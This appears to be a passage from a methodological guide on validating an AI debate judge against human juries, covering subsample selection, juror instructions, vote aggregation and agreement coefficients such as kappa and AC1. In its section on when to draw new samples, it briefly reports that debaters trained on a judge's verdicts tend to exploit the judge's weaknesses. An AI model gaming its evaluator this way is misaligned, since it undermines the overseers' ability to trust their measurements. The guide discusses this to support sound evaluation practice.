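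*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects the whole subset at once. It draws 20 random subsets, measures how well the judge's scores match other models' scores on each, and keeps the subset where this agreement is closest to that on the full list. People label only that subset. The method assumes that a subset with typical agreement between models will also have typical agreement between the judge and people.

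Tests of this method used five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, with 5 to 50 items selected from 300. The average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In a medical example, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, which would save $1,041.67 at five minutes a label and $500 an hour.

These averages somewhat overstate the method's advantage in practice, because a laboratory draws its subsample only once. When Unell and colleagues averaged the error over 40 trials, Metric Match beat random selection in 84% of comparisons. In single trials it did so only 54% of the time, and about half the time with 50 labels. Its advantage may come mostly from avoiding occasional large errors.

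Unell and colleagues give up an unbiased estimate in exchange for a smaller typical error. This is reasonable with ten labels, when random error can be much larger than any other error. The trade is less reasonable with 300, and they didn't test that many labels. The selection also makes the inclusion probabilities hard to calculate directly. A laboratory could estimate them by simulating the selection thousands of times, but Metric Match doesn't use these probabilities.

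A subset chosen for one statistic may work poorly for another. On one dataset's ratings of coherence, Metric Match beat random selection in 94% of comparisons for Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two judges rank items. It never beat random selection for Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient. A variant that matched the spread of the scores instead raised the win rate for alpha from 72% to 89% across all datasets, but lowered the rate for Spearman's correlation from 88% to 81%.

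None of this tests whether such a subset would help estimate the overall shift. A laboratory that wants to estimate agreement, the overall shift and some differential shifts from the same 300 debates is better off drawing them at random and recording each debate's inclusion probability. Weighting each debate by the inverse of that probability then gives an unbiased estimate of any average over the list, though some estimates will be more precise than others.

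### When to draw again

The 300 debates represent the list the laboratory drew them from. Debates it runs next month could not have been selected, so the old agreement rate applies to them only if nothing relevant has changed.

The debaters may change most, especially if the laboratory trains them on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debaters in training tend to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless some rule restricts them. The judge can then become less accurate without changing, because it faces arguments designed to fool it. A check made before training would miss this, so the laboratory needs to draw new debates for the humans to judge as training goes on.

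A new model judge also needs a new check, and so does an old one with a new prompt. *Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a search and recommendation system, treats validation as applying to the whole instrument, including the model's version, prompt, scoring rules and decision threshold. If the debates stay the same, the laboratory can run the new judge on the 300 transcripts and reuse the juries' verdicts. But once it adjusts the prompt in response to the results, the 300 become tuning data, and it has to draw a new sample from the debates that the juries haven't seen.

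New topics need a new draw because a judge that does well on science questions may do badly on policy questions. A small extra draw takes little work, but it can reveal only large problems. When *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 5.5 among the models it studied, it checked its judge on 21 of the new model's responses, one for each combination of seven prompts and three subject areas. That check could reveal that the judge failed badly on the new model, but it could not detect a shift of five points.

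## Composing and instructing the human jury

The 300 debates in the subsample need 900 votes, three for each. The laboratory has to decide who casts them, what those people see and how their votes become a verdict. Any of these choices can change the juries' 51% for A, and therefore the overall shift.

### Who should sit

If the laboratory wants to know whom people find persuasive, or which side of a value question they favour, the jurors should come from the population whose reactions matter. For questions of fact, experts will usually make fewer mistakes. But an expert who already knows the answer, like a model judge on a familiar topic, can name the winner without weighing the arguments. To test whether debate helps people supervise systems that know more than they do, the laboratory needs jurors who don't know the answer.

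Experts and lay people may also notice different faults. In an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, Tallam imagines a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late.

Jurors' prior beliefs can matter more than their expertise. Carro and colleagues used Prolific, a website for paid study participants, to recruit native English speakers with a 95% approval rate. Before the debate, each person chose between a true and a false general statement about the topic. The researchers later sorted some of these people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. In half of the groups, most members had initially chosen the true statement. These groups were right 83.3%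 of the time after the debate, compared with 41.7% for the groups in which most members had chosen the false statement.

A laboratory that happened to recruit mainly from one camp could therefore get very different verdicts from one that recruited mainly from the other. The study kept the camps roughly equal, removing responses at random from the larger one where necessary, so its overall results describe an evenly divided pool rather than the public. A laboratory can ask about relevant opinions at recruitment, match the mix of opinions to the population it cares about, and assign jurors to debates at random. Asking just before the debate is riskier, because people may defend the answer they have just given.

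Screening jurors by how well they agree with one another suits factual questions, where disagreement usually means somebody is wrong, but on questions of value it removes people for holding minority views. Khan and colleagues used this kind of screening in part.

### What jurors see and what they decide

For a fair comparison, jurors should read the same transcript as the model and answer the same question, because "Who argued better?" and "Which answer is correct?" can have different answers in the same debate. If the model's prompt contains a rule, such as an instruction to ignore length, the laboratory should also give jurors that rule when testing how well the model applies it. When studying whom people find persuasive, the laboratory should leave the rule out of both sets of instructions.

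Jurors shouldn't know which system is which. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write that the ideal debate judge has neutral prior beliefs and doesn't know which side the untrusted model favours. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people answered difficult questions with a language model's help. On factual questions, people did best when they didn't consult the model, and conversations that ended in a wrong answer were longer on average (5.6 human turns against 4.5). They suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A juror who recognises the more famous system in a debate could defer to it in the same way.

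If a debater mentions its developer in a speech, jurors can still identify the system after its name is replaced with "Debater 1" or "Debater 2". The laboratory should remove such clues before the model judge reads the transcripts, or run the judge again on the edited versions, so that the jurors and the model read the same text.

Speaking order needs randomising too, since a juror may favour whoever comes first. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write each round simultaneously, which let them show the two arguments in either order. Swapping the order doesn't work when the second speaker replies to the first, because the reply would then come before the argument it answers. The laboratory then has to randomise which system opens when it runs the debates. A preference for the first speaker will still cause errors, but they won't systematically favour A.

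A few practice debates help, because people's standards can change as they work. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, from the University of New Hampshire, cites research by Shankar and colleagues on "criteria drift", in which people refine their criteria while grading. If every juror saw the debates in the same order, they would judge the later ones by different standards from the earlier ones. Giving each juror a random order spreads the drift across all the debates.

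### Why jurors must not see the model's verdict

Jurors could be shown the model's verdict and asked to correct it, which sounds quicker than judging from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this kind of review in an experiment with 410 annotators. The main task used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote with whichever of 20 themes applied, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

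One group of annotators worked unaided, and their majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested for the same quotes. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, and their majorities chose 81% to 87% of them. Annotators followed the suggestions whether they appeared as a plain list, a list marked as coming from AI, or highlighted options. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 had a smaller effect.

These labels made the model look better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. The findings about the conversations also changed. Unaided annotators marked four quotes as showing people basing vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw the suggestions as a plain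 list marked 19.

The laboratory couldn't detect this drift by checking whether jurors agreed with one another, because the suggestions also increased that agreement. All five unaided annotators chose the same suggested label 8% of the time, compared with 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Annotators also took longer with the suggestions, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

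Themes in a conversation are vaguer than a choice between two debaters, so jurors might drift less. Schroeder and colleagues also note that experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. But even moderate drift would matter in the invented example. Suppose jurors who saw the model's verdict adopted it in half of the 57 debates where they would otherwise have disagreed, whichever system it favoured. Agreement would rise from 81% to about 90%, and the overall shift would fall from 5 points to about 2.5, even though the model's verdicts were the same.

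The University of New Hampshire article accepts that people should grade first, but objects that this leaves them without support in a hard task, especially when they must give a long answer a single numerical score. Choosing between two debaters is simpler, and the debaters point out what to look for. If jurors still need help, a neutral glossary is safer than the model's opinion. Staff can examine the discordant pairs after the votes are in, as long as they keep the original votes.

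### Jurors who consult a chatbot

An online juror can paste a transcript into a chatbot and secretly submit its answer. This does the most damage if the chatbot resembles the model judge. Suppose each juror has a one-in-five chance of submitting the model judge's verdict instead of their own. A three-person jury that would have voted two to one against the model sides with it if either juror in the majority does this, which happens in $1 - 0.8^2 = 36\%$ of such cases. A jury that would have been unanimous against the model changes sides only if at least two jurors do this, which happens about 10% of the time. No jury that already agreed with the model changes sides, so every change raises the rate of agreement between the jury and the model.

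It is hard to know how often jurors consult outside sources, since those who break the rule have little reason to admit it. Carro and colleagues told participants not to consult chatbots, websites or books. They also included an attention check, reviewed submissions by hand, and excluded people who failed the check or finished quickly. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 responses. These checks remove careless participants, but someone who read the debate and then asked a chatbot could pass them all.

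A laboratory can make copying harder by showing transcripts as images, though many chatbots can read images. It can also supervise some juries and check whether their verdicts match the model's less often than those of unsupervised juries on similar debates. A clear gap would suggest that unsupervised jurors are using AI, although supervision may also make people read more carefully. A fixed fee per debate also rewards speed. Carro and colleagues paid an average of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on the experiment.

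The laboratory should not exclude jurors simply because they often agree with the model. Some honest jurors will, and removing them would make the model look worse than it is. The laboratory should write its exclusion rules before comparing any votes with the model's verdicts.

### Turning votes into a verdict

With two debaters and three jurors who must each choose one, a majority vote always produces a winner. Ties become possible if jurors may abstain or one drops out. A reserve juror can settle a tie, and a coin toss is fair but adds random error. The model's verdict must never break a tie, because that would count every tied debate as an agreement. If jurors may declare a draw, the model should have the same option. The laboratory should publish whichever rule it uses. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on evaluating long texts, in which fewer than a third explained how the researchers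 resolved disagreements between reviewers.

Carro and colleagues compared several ways of combining people's judgements. The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated over groups for voting and over participants' individual answers for discussion.

| Method | Sample | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 groups | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
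| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Discussion with two models | 105 people | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

The rise under each voting rule was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the rules barely differed from each other. After the debate, majority voting got 45 of the 72 groups right and weighted voting got 47. With so few groups, each rule's accuracy has a standard error of almost six percentage points. The researchers formed the groups afterwards from people who had taken part in other experiments, so the groups never met.

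Voting improved accuracy by 19 points, compared with a net gain of 13 points for individuals after the debate. Of the 216 people in the groups, 43 switched from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. When jurors are independent and close to 50% accurate, a majority vote of three turns each point of individual improvement into about one and a half points for the group, which alone would turn 13 points into roughly 19. Before the debate, when individuals were probably right less than half the time, voting would have made their results worse.

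A *confidence-weighted vote* gives more weight to jurors who are surer of their choice. If the weights are simply the jurors' confidence scores, one juror at 95 outvotes two at 40 and 45. Weighting helps only if confident jurors are right more often. In this study they were right more often after debates, but people who heard a single adviser became more confident (from 57 to 73 out of 100) while their accuracy slipped from 51.3% to 48.8%. Recchia and colleagues likewise found that people grew more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. For value questions, a juror's certainty is little reason to give them more say. A laboratory can record confidence and report the weighted result alongside the majority, without using the weights to decide the verdict.

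Reporting *vote shares*, the fraction of jurors who chose each side, shows whether a debate split the jury or everyone thought A had won, which a majority verdict does not. The two measures can also give A different scores. If, in every debate, 60% of people would choose A, then A gets about 60% of the votes, but juries of three name A the winner in 64.8% of debates and juries of five in 68.3%. A laboratory that wants to know how many people prefer A should report vote shares. If it reports majority verdicts, every jury should be the same size, or A's score will depend partly on how many jurors turned up.

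Discussion did little to improve accuracy. Of the 127 people who discussed a debate with other people, six switched from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. The conversations lasted 3 to 10 minutes under a neutral coordinator, and longer ones might work better. Talking to two models instead of other people improved accuracy slightly, but the gain was not statistically significant.

Group discussion can also push people to conform. Carro and colleagues saw conformity in panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. When the panel didn't have to agree, the judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, against 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Human jurors may behave differently, but discussion still makes their votes depend on one another. A laboratory that wants jurors to discuss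 debates should collect their independent votes first and compare those with the model's verdicts.

### How many jurors to a debate

Adding jurors reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each juror is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three jurors vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are (0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784). With five such jurors, the chances of five, four and three correct votes (0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309) add up to 83.7%.

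Jurors who read the same transcript are rarely independent in this way, because a debate that misleads one person is likely to mislead others. The next table keeps average individual accuracy at 70% but changes how the errors are spread across debates. The middle column uses the same mix of debates as the earlier example of two judges, with 90% accuracy on easy debates and 50% on hard ones. In the last column, jurors are right 90% of the time on three-fifths of the debates but only 40% of the time on the rest, where the wrong side has the more convincing case.

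| Jurors | All debates equally hard | Half easy, half a coin flip | Two-fifths misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Very many | 100% | 75% | 60% |

When debates differ in difficulty, most of the possible gain comes from the first three jurors. When some debates are misleading, a larger jury eventually does worse than a single juror, because it settles more reliably on the wrong answer in those debates. Adding jurors who make the same mistakes can't correct this, but adding jurors with different backgrounds might, if they make different mistakes.

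### More debates or more jurors

The same 900 votes could cover 900 debates with one juror each, 300 with three, or 180 with five. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, examines this trade-off between the number of items and the number of raters per item. The Decoder's advice on numbers of raters is based on this study.

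Researchers simulated human ratings based on real datasets, together with two models. One model answered exactly as the people did, and the other was worse because the researchers mixed noise into its answers. They tried totals of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and checked when a statistical test could detect that the first model was better.

The result depended on how the models were scored. One score was the share of items on which a model's most common answer matched the human raters' most common answer. The other, *total variation*, compared the full spread of answers, so a 60–40 split counted as different from a 90–10 split. The table gives the smallest budget needed to detect the difference at a fixed noise level, and the number of raters per item that worked best within that budget.

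| Ratings simulated from | Most common answer | Full spread |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

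When items were scored by their most common answer, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five cases. Extra raters make each item's majority more stable, but on a fixed budget they leave room for fewer items, so the comparison depends heavily on which items are chosen. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings of toxic comments, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with 2,500 items and one rater each. This fell to 65% with 250 items and ten raters each, and to 41% with 25 items and a hundred raters each, counting ties as failures. Taking the majority of more raters also helped the worse model, because it averaged out some of that model's noise.

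Measuring the spread of opinion takes many raters per item, because one vote can't show whether people split 60–40 or 90–10. Korn and Welty (2026) warn in *Building better AI benchmarks* that even a larger budget can lead to unreliable conclusions if the balance of items and raters is wrong.

Other studies differ on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible when the analysis kept the variation between responses instead of averaging it away.

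The invented laboratory is comparing majority verdicts on a two-way choice, so these results favour more debates and smaller juries. With one juror on each of 900 debates, the standard error of A's share would be about 1.7 points instead of 2.9. But each verdict would depend on a single person, and the laboratory couldn't tell whether jurors disagree with the model more than they disagree with one another. Three jurors are a reasonable compromise. Pandita and colleagues' evidence for using fewer comes from simulations that they haven't checked against newly collected ratings. Their worse model was also noisy rather than biased towards one side.

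Their simulations also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings together with the people who gave them. In the toxicity dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Allowing for this raised the number of ratings needed to compare models on majority accuracy from 500 to 2,500. One rater per comment was still the best choice, but the ratings carried less information than the same number from different people would have.

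The same problem arises if a few jurors cast most of the 900 votes. Hiding the systems' names and randomising their order stops a juror from consistently favouring A by name or position, but a juror can still prefer A's style. Suppose this gives any two votes by the same juror a correlation of 0.05. If 30 jurors judge 30 debates each, the formula for cluster sampling shows that their 900 votes estimate A's share about as precisely as 367 independent votes. If 300 jurors judge three debates each, their votes are equivalent to 818 independent votes. The larger pool costs more to recruit and train, but it keeps a few people's tastes from deciding the result.

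## Agreement coefficients and what each measures

In the invented example, the model and the juries name the same winner in 81% of the subsample. This share is their *raw agreement*, usually written as 0.81. It is less impressive than it sounds, because two judges who tossed coins would match about half the time.

Most agreement coefficients allow for such luck by putting raw agreement on a new scale:

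$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a comparison of 43 agreement measures. The measures commonly used when judges choose a winner differ mainly in how they define chance.

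### Four definitions of chance

*Cohen's kappa*, which dates from 1960, keeps each judge's own share of verdicts for A but supposes that the judge hands them out without regard to the debates. The model names A in 56% of debates and the juries in 51%. By chance they would both name A in 0.56 × 0.51 = 28.6% of debates and both name B in 0.44 × 0.49 = 21.6%, so $p_e$ is 0.501:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.81 - 0.501}{1 - 0.501} = 0.62$$

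*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed share of disagreements, 0.19. $D_e$, the expected share, is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 600 (321 for A and 279 for B) differ, which is 2 × 321 × 279 / (600 × 599) = 0.498. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.19/0.498 = 0.62. Because it pools the verdicts, alpha treats the two judges as interchangeable, whereas kappa uses each judge's own split between A and B.

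*Prevalence-adjusted kappa* (PABAK) sets chance agreement at one half, as if each judge tossed a fair coin. The formula becomes $2p_o - 1$, which is 0.62 here. With two options, PABAK equals two older coefficients, the G-index and Bennett's S, which set chance agreement at one divided by the number of options. Hayes and Krippendorff object that S rises when the instructions offer options that nobody uses. If the laboratory had allowed draws and no judge had declared one, chance agreement would fall to one third and S would rise from 0.62 to 0.72 on identical verdicts.

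*Gwet's AC1* comes from Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. Gwet reasons that judges can agree by luck only if at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some cases. A guess between two options matches the other judge half the time. Nobody can observe how often judges guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they split their verdicts. If $p$ is the average of the two judges' shares for A, the estimated rate of guessing is $4p(1-p)$. This is 1 when the verdicts split evenly and falls towards 0 as one side takes them all. Half of it gives the chance term:

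$$p_e = 2p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 0.535, $p_e$ is 0.498 and AC1 is 0.62.

The verdicts split almost evenly, which puts chance agreement close to one half however it is defined. All four coefficients therefore come to 0.62, so this laboratory can use any of them.

Like raw agreement, the four coefficients don't show the model's lean. The next table keeps the 243 agreements fixed and changes only how the 57 discordant pairs split. The last column gives the ordinary correlation between the verdicts, with A coded as 1 and B as 0.

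| Discordant pairs for A and for B | Overall shift | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | PABAK | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 and 28 | 0.3 points | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 36 and 21 | 5 points | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 57 and 0 | 19 points | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

When every disagreement favours A, three of the coefficients do not change and kappa rises slightly. Judges who give A different shares of their verdicts would agree less often by chance, so the same raw agreement produces a higher kappa. Hayes and Krippendorff criticise kappa for this, because systematic disagreement is a fault and should not improve the score.

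### A heavy favourite

Suppose the laboratory also compares A with a much weaker system, which this table again calls B, and has juries judge 300 of those debates:

| | Jury names A | Jury names B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model names A** | 270 | 12 | 282 |
| **Model names B** | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| **Total** | 282 | 18 | 300 |

The model and the juries match on 276 debates, and both give A 94% of the wins, so there is no overall shift. Raw agreement has risen from 0.81 to 0.92. The coefficients, which all stood at 0.62 in the even contest, now range from 0.29 to 0.91:

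| Coefficient | Chance agreement, even contest | Value | Chance agreement, heavy favourite | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.501 | 0.62 | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Alpha | 0.502 | 0.62 | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| PABAK | 0.500 | 0.62 | 0.500 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.498 | 0.62 | 0.113 | 0.91 |

Two judges who each chose A at random 94% of the time would agree on 88.7% of debates. The model and juries agreed 3.3 points more often than that, out of a possible 11.3, which gives the kappa of 0.29. AC1's formula is based on the assumption that judges with such lopsided verdicts rarely guess, so its estimate of chance agreement is only 11.3%.

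### Which coefficient is right

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, trace statisticians' argument over tables like this to two papers from 1990. In the first, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes. Kappa can be low when agreement is high, if most cases fall into one category. For the same level of agreement, kappa can also be higher when two raters use the categories in different proportions than when they use them in similar ones. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate the second paradox with two tables that both have 60% agreement. Kappa is 0.17 when both raters say "yes" to 60 of 100 cases, and 0.26 when one says "yes" to 60 and the other to 30.

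Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each category. For A, this is twice the number of debates that both judges give to A, divided by the total number of verdicts for A from the two judges. In the contest with the heavy favourite, agreement is 540/564 = 0.96 for A and 12/36 = 0.33 for B. Each judge usually matches the other's verdicts for A but not those for B. In the even contest, agreement is 0.82 for A and 0.80 for B.

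In 1993, Byrt and colleagues proposed PABAK, along with two numbers to report beside kappa. Their *bias index* is the difference between the two kinds of discordant pair, divided by the number of debates, which is the overall shift under another name. Their *prevalence index* is the difference between the two kinds of agreement, divided by the same total. With $BI$ and $PI$ for these two indices, a little algebra gives

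$$\kappa = \frac{\text{PABAK} - PI^2 + BI^2}{1 - PI^2 + BI^2}$$

This equation accounts for both paradoxes. For the heavy favourite, $PI$ is (270 − 6)/300 = 0.88 and $BI$ is zero, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.774)/(1 − 0.774) = 0.29, compared with a PABAK of 0.84. A larger shift in either direction raises $BI^2$ and therefore kappa.

Gwet objects that kappa can change even when the judges' accuracy doesn't. Suppose two judges each pick the deserving winner 95% of the time, whichever side that is, and err independently. They agree on 90.5% of debates, however often each side deserves to win. If A deserves to win half of the debates, kappa is 0.81, but if A deserves to win 95% of them, kappa falls to 0.45. AC1 rises from 0.81 to 0.89, staying close to the raw agreement, while PABAK remains at 0.81.

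Gwet also tested the coefficients in simulations where 95% of cases belonged to one category and each rater guessed 5% of the time. On average, kappa came out 32% to 39% below the true value, and AC1 less than 1% below it. But the simulated raters tossed a fair coin whenever they guessed and were otherwise always right. AC1's formula comes from nearly the same assumptions, so this result is weak evidence that AC1 would be accurate for judges who guess in some other way.

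Several later papers favor AC1. Xie (2013) prefers it to kappa for two raters and two categories. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that the first paradox tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than about 60% of cases, and recommends AC1 beyond that point. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B-statistic instead, though they found that both it and AC1 stayed closer to raw agreement when one category dominated.

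Hayes and Krippendorff check reliability for a different purpose, which is to find out whether verdicts reflect real differences between the cases, so that other judges following the same instructions would reproduce them. On this view, 270 shared verdicts for A are weak evidence, because the judges might have given them whatever the debaters said. A later paper by Krippendorff develops measures of how much information a set of data contains about reliability, and compares them to the power of a statistical test. The debate verdicts contain little such information, because A nearly always wins. At least one judge chose B in only 30 of the 300 debates, and both did so in six.

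Critics have responded with criticisms of their own. *Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* lists 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities in agreement coefficients and links them to 24 assumptions, most of which it says had never been examined in the literature. Part of the dispute is over what "reliability" means. Many researchers take it to mean agreement between coders, and *Do not force agreement* (2016) accuses Krippendorff of redefining it after once treating the two as synonyms himself.

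Kappa and Gwet's coefficient are based on different assumptions about what judges do when they can't decide, and the table of verdicts looks the same whichever assumption is right. If undecided judges toss a coin, they will rarely both pick A 94% of the time, so Gwet's low estimate of chance agreement makes sense. If they fall back on the favourite, perhaps because they recognise its style, they will often agree without having judged anything, and kappa's high estimate is closer to the truth.

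A judge that named A in every debate without reading it would match these juries on 282 debates, or 94%, compared with 92% for the real model. Its AC1 would be 0.94, also higher than the real model's, but its kappa would be zero. This is a strong reason not to rely on AC1 if a laboratory needs to know whether the model can recognise the debates B won. The model's kappa of 0.29 is a better indication of its weakness on those debates, and the count is better still, since the model chose B in six of the 18 debates that juries gave to B.

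But if the laboratory wants to report only A's share of the wins, the low kappa here is no reason to distrust the model's figure. The model and the jury both give A 94% of the wins, so the model's poor record on B's wins has not distorted that share in this sample.

### The gap between raw agreement and kappa in practice

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 model judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 expert-judged comparisons between chatbot answers, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51, although it matched the experts on 85% of comparisons. Norman and colleagues recommend kappa or alpha as the headline figure.

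Correction for chance can't explain most of the gap between a raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.48. Norman and colleagues, who state the kappa of 0.48, put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because the experts could choose either answer or a tie. At that level, raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.78. The gap more likely arises because they left out the comparisons the experts had called ties when calculating raw agreement, but apparently kept them in for kappa.

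For example, suppose juries judge 300 debates and name A in 120, B in 120 and a draw in 60, while the model never declares a draw and names each side 150 times. If the model matches the juries on 204 of the 240 debates with a winner, raw agreement on those debates is 85% and kappa is 0.70. Over all 300 debates, raw agreement is 68%. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40, so kappa falls to 0.47.

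On RewardBench, where judges choose between two answers, the average gap between raw agreement and kappa was only about 10 points. When chance agreement is one half, the gap equals the share of disagreements, $1 - p_o$, as it does in the invented example (0.81 − 0.62 = 0.19). Judges disagreed with RewardBench's labels on about 9% of pairs, so the gap was close to the 9 points this formula gives. A large gap is therefore not a separate fault in a judge.

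RewardBench is also an extreme case of one label being correct more often than the other. In its standard layout, the better answer always comes first, so the correct label is always "A" and kappa is zero for every judge, however accurate. When Norman and colleagues randomised the positions, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.90.

A laboratory can do something similar with debates by having A speak first in a random half of them and recording each verdict as "first speaker" or "second speaker" instead of "A" or "B". Both judges will then name the first speaker about half the time. In the heavy-favourite example, the same 300 pairs of verdicts that gave a kappa of 0.29 would now give about 0.84. The higher figure includes the agreement expected from both judges knowing that A usually wins, which the lower figure excludes. Anyone reporting a kappa should therefore state how they labelled the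 verdicts.

Researchers also calculate agreement between repeated runs of one judge. In Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha across runs, 0.992, but changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. On JudgeBench, where each pair has an objectively correct answer, its kappa was 0.29.

The ranking of judges depended on the benchmark too. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. On MT-Bench, all the judges' kappas were between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences could move a judge many places.

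### Where the verbal labels came from

Papers often translate kappa into words. The usual scale comes from two biostatisticians, Landis and Koch, who proposed it in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide. No experiment showed that decisions become safe at 0.61. The invented laboratory's kappa of 0.62 counts as "substantial", but it would probably have counted as "moderate" if the model and juries had matched on five fewer debates. The sampling error of a kappa from 300 debates is larger than the change those five debates would make.

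The label also depends on the coefficient. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorder diagnoses, reports a case where kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757 on the same data, so the agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1. The labels become almost meaningless when there is a heavy favourite, since the verdicts in the example are "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

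One cannot interpret a kappa without knowing the data behind it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed ten studies in which kappa between model judges and human experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. In one case, raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59, which the review treats as a sign that one category dominated. But if the experts chose between two categories and used each equally often, raw agreement of 0.80 would still give a kappa of only 0.60.

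A better standard is how much harm a wrong verdict would do in the laboratory's own use, or how well people agree with one another on the same debates, which the labels don't reflect.

### Draws, scores, rankings and missing votes

The coefficients above suit a plain choice of winner. Other kinds of verdict need other statistics:

| What the judges give | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| A winner | Kappa, or alpha |
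| A winner or a draw | Kappa with three categories, or weighted kappa |
| Ordered scores | Weighted kappa, or an intraclass correlation |
| A ranking of several systems | Kendall's tau |
| Votes from several jurors, some missing | Alpha |

If judges may declare a draw, ordinary kappa counts a draw against a win for A as a complete disagreement, the same as a win for B against a win for A. *Weighted kappa* can treat it as a smaller one. It gives each combination of verdicts a penalty $w_{ij}$ and compares the observed penalties with those expected by chance:

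$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

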